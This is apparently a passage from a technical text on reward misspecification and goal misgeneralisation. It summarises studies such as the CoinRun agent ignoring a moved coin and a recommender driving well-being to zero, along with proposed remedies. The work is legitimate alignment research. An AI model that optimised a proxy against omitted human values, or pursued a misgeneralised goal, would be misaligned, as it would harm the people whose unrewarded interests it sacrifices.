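Leaving a feature out of the reward can do harm even when the agent represents that feature perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, and human utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. The robot's reward, called a proxy, rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can be.

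The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

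| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| The system has used up the spare resources | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Best state for the proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The final state can be better than the first. If all four attributes had started at 1, utility would have risen from 4 to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being fell to zero.

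A second theorem gives the conditions under which a loss is certain. First, for every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility stays above u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any proxy that omits this attribute then eventually pushes utility down to u or below. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if returns diminish, meaning that the more of an attribute there is, the less utility another unit of resources adds, until the gain approaches zero.

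Without compactness, the robot may do no damage. Suppose there are two attributes whose sum can't exceed 10, and utility is their sum. A robot rewarded for the first can keep trading away the second, unit for unit, and utility stays at 10.

The theorems don't cover what the robot represents. An omitted attribute that uses shared resources is usually one the robot needs to know about. A recommender must track how much space diverse content takes up in order to give that space to advertisements, but it doesn't need to know that people value diversity. The car's failure is different because a car that represents frightened and calm cyclists identically can't respond to fright. The recommender is easier to fix because a designer can add a reward for diversity, which it already tracks, while the car would first have to learn to tell frightened cyclists from calm ones.

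The theorems also assume that the robot optimises its proxy completely, which an agent with an inaccurate model can't do. They don't cover attributes that use no resources, since the robot gains nothing by reducing them.

### A coin at the end of the level

A feature that merely correlates with the reward can cause a different error. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

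During training, "next to the coin" and "next to the end wall" described the same states. An abstraction based on either one loses no reward, so no theory of value preservation can predict which one the agent will learn. That must depend on something else, such as which feature its network learns more easily.

The agent still collects some coins on its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved and jumped to the right. They suggest that the agent's small advantage comes from avoiding monsters and pits.

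Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimates across 950 images. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right and the value estimate to favor being at the wall, so neither had learned the goal of reaching the coin. The DQN and PPO networks in the labyrinth likewise grouped positions differently depending on whether they were learning values or actions.

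Features that an agent needs to get reward can cause a similar error. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

A designer can make this mistake in the reward itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal gives the agent a large reward M but then makes it wait a long time. If a faulty reward also gives M/20 for each step at an intermediate goal, the agent stays there forever. With M at 100 and a wait of about 100 steps, staying earns 5 points per step, compared with roughly 1 for pursuing the final goal.

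### How much variety corrects the goal

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes were harder, and an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

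Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few varied levels may not be enough to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose that the best total reward in any level is at most 1, and that the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour in only a fraction α of the levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, the agent can end with the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε.

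Their alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that comes within ε of the best result against this adversary is also within ε of the best for every mixture of levels. This guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the revealing levels and the reward is correct in them.

In three grid games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of all levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Adversarial training generally needed fewer revealing levels. The best version calculated the shortfall exactly and worked at every share tested above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. A version that estimated the shortfall did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

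An agent may represent the intended goal even when it pursues a different one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. In about 5,000 new mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese about 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was near. Eleven of the 128 channels in one of its middle layers tracked the cheese.

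To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network towards a location the researchers had chosen. The network had therefore kept the feature that mattered to its designers, the cheese's location, and used it, but not always as they intended.

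### Selecting human concepts by their Q-values

Further evidence against the pessimistic claim comes from Raman and colleagues, who found that human concepts can be good ones for earning reward. Their method, *decision-relevant selection*, starts with a bank of yes-or-no concepts and a trained policy. It estimates Q-values for the states that the policy visits, and measures how far apart two states are by

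D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

It then selects a fixed number of concepts to minimise

Σ D(s, s′)(1 − Y(s, s′)),

where the sum runs over pairs of states, and Y is 1 if at least one selected concept separates the pair and 0 if none does. Leaving a pair unseparated therefore costs more if its Q-values are very different. The selected concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the policy takes different actions, or slightly fewer if that is impossible.

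Finding the best selection is NP-hard in general, but the method took less than ten minutes on each task because few combinations of concepts occur in practice. Pong's bank of 228 concepts allows 2²²⁸ combinations, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951.

Raman and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, allowing it a quarter of the concepts in each bank. With accurate readings of every concept, it beat three simpler selection methods on four tasks but did poorly on the fifth, Pong. Its margin over the best of them was 159% in Cart Pole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, 28% in a grid world with a key and a door, and 5% in the Atari game Boxing.

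In the grid world, the method chose 11 of 44 concepts. On average, it kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing and one of the two for whether the door was open. It kept none of the five concepts for the key's horizontal position. A method that preferred concepts whose answers varied most selected none of the direction concepts.

Raman and colleagues compared decision-relevant selection with hand-picked concepts on a different kind of task, identifying birds in photographs. This task has no rewards, so they set the distance between two photographs at 1 if the birds were of different species. Most earlier researchers used 112 hand-picked concepts out of the 312 available, and decision-relevant selection picked the same 112. With only 80 of those concepts, accuracy was within 0.6% of the full set's.

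This match is weak evidence that value leads to human concepts. The simple method that selected for varied answers also picked the same 112, and because people wrote the bank, no method could have returned a concept that nobody had thought of. The banks for the five reward-based tasks consist mainly of positions, speeds and body measurements, and contain little that people value but the reward leaves out. Suppose a bank included whether a cyclist is frightened, and frightened cyclists rode no differently from calm ones. Separating the two groups would not reduce the sum, so the method would have no basis for selecting that concept.

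### Ways to keep a feature

The most direct remedy is to train the agent on more reward functions. Each new function can only add to what the agent must keep, as with agents that have many goals. But a new function makes the agent keep track of the cyclist's fright only if the fright affects that reward. Grimm and colleagues prove a related result for value-equivalent models. Adding a function narrows the set of acceptable models only if it isn't a weighted sum of functions already included. For example, if the existing functions measure journey time and collisions, adding a weighted sum of the two doesn't narrow the set.

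Keeping ten more independent yes-or-no features multiplies the number of abstract states by 1,024. A network that stores the features separately needs about ten more bits, but it has to learn how each feature changes. If the designer later gives one of these features more weight in the reward, the agent already represents it.

Training the agent to predict its observations keeps features without anyone having to list them, but it keeps whatever is visible and predictable, including much that nobody cares about. Capacity then goes to what takes up most of the image, so a decoder can leave out the ball in Breakout. Prediction may also miss the cyclist's fright, because the fright may not be visible.

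Learning how the world works regardless of reward also makes it easier to change goals, as Kandemir and Çelikok show for agents that must decide what to explore. They compare an agent that tracks its uncertainty about values under the current reward with one that tracks its uncertainty about the transitions. With a fixed reward, the second agent has no advantage, and its regret bound is higher by a factor of up to the square root of the number of abstract states. But if an adversary chooses each new reward after seeing the agent's data, the first agent's regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes, while the second's grows only with the square root of that number. The new rewards in this result depend only on the abstract states, so the result doesn't help when a new reward depends on a distinction the abstraction has already dropped.

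Another remedy is to keep the agent uncertain about the reward. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI, to compare CoinRun's training levels with images from 50 test levels, without access to test rewards. The algorithm produced two hypotheses, one that rewarded reaching the coin and one that rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level. An agent that maximised the average of the two reached the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person chose the correct hypothesis after seeing one image for each, an agent trained on it reached the coin in 71.70%.

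An uncertain agent has to keep every distinction that matters under any of its hypotheses. If two hypotheses need m and n groups of states, keeping both sets of distinctions can take up to m × n groups. The benefit is that human feedback can then correct the goal, and in CoinRun one bit was enough. This works well for features that correlate with the reward, since both hypotheses fit the training data. It is less promising for the cyclist, because if the car often frightened cyclists in training and its reward never fell, the data are evidence against any hypothesis that includes a penalty for fright.

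Penalties for side effects don't require a hypothesis about what people value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if a robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, any increase in the proxy raises utility by the same amount, provided the proxy matches utility when those attributes stay fixed. The recommender would stop at a utility of 19.5 instead of falling to 14.1, but it would not reach 20.

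Such a penalty needs a measure of change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) to compare the likely states of the world with those that would have occurred had the agent never existed. This measure would count a vase the delivery robot breaks but not a screen that flickers by itself. However, the agent would have to represent nearly everything it can affect and what would have happened otherwise. A penalty calculated from the agent's existing groups would be less demanding, but it would miss any change within a group. For example, a car that puts frightened and calm cyclists in the same group would receive no penalty for frightening one.

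People can also update the proxy as the world changes. At the start, another unit of resources spent on revenue or engagement adds twice as much utility as one spent on diversity or well-being, so the designers were right to reward the first two. They should have changed the proxy when all four attributes reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the robot also leaves alone the attributes the proxy omits, and returns diminish, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best possible state. But someone has to keep measuring all four attributes, and well-being is the hardest to measure.

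### Correcting the reward later

Suppose the car's designer notices the frightened cyclists and adds a penalty for close passes. If the designer keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the later layers, the correction can't work, because those layers receive the same input for close and wide passes that share an encoding and so must produce the same output for both.

If the encoder can still learn, the penalty can train it to separate the two, provided the car's sensors pick up the difference. A car that stored its raw camera images could learn from old journeys once someone labelled the close passes, but one that stored only its compressed states would have to gather new experience. So would the language-model agents that replace their raw text with a compact memory. Language models may have an advantage, since at least some concepts from their initial training survive training on rewards.

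Old goals can interfere with new ones even when the network is free to change. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in small mazes, then retrained most of them on a different object. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with one pair in each maze. The agents' choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the other pairs.

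After retraining, the agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the new feature much less than they would have otherwise. For example, an agent retrained from a red cross to a black cross would tend to rely on the shape and learn little about the colour. Brown and Young measured what the agents pursued, so the agents may still have represented features they seemed to ignore.

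A corrected reward usually has much in common with the old one. The car still has to arrive quickly and avoid collisions, and if Brown and Young's result carries over, these goals could slow its learning about close passes. Learning about close passes is also harder when they are rare. If they matter on only one journey in a thousand, then under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem the car can ignore the new penalty and still come within 0.001 of the best average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.
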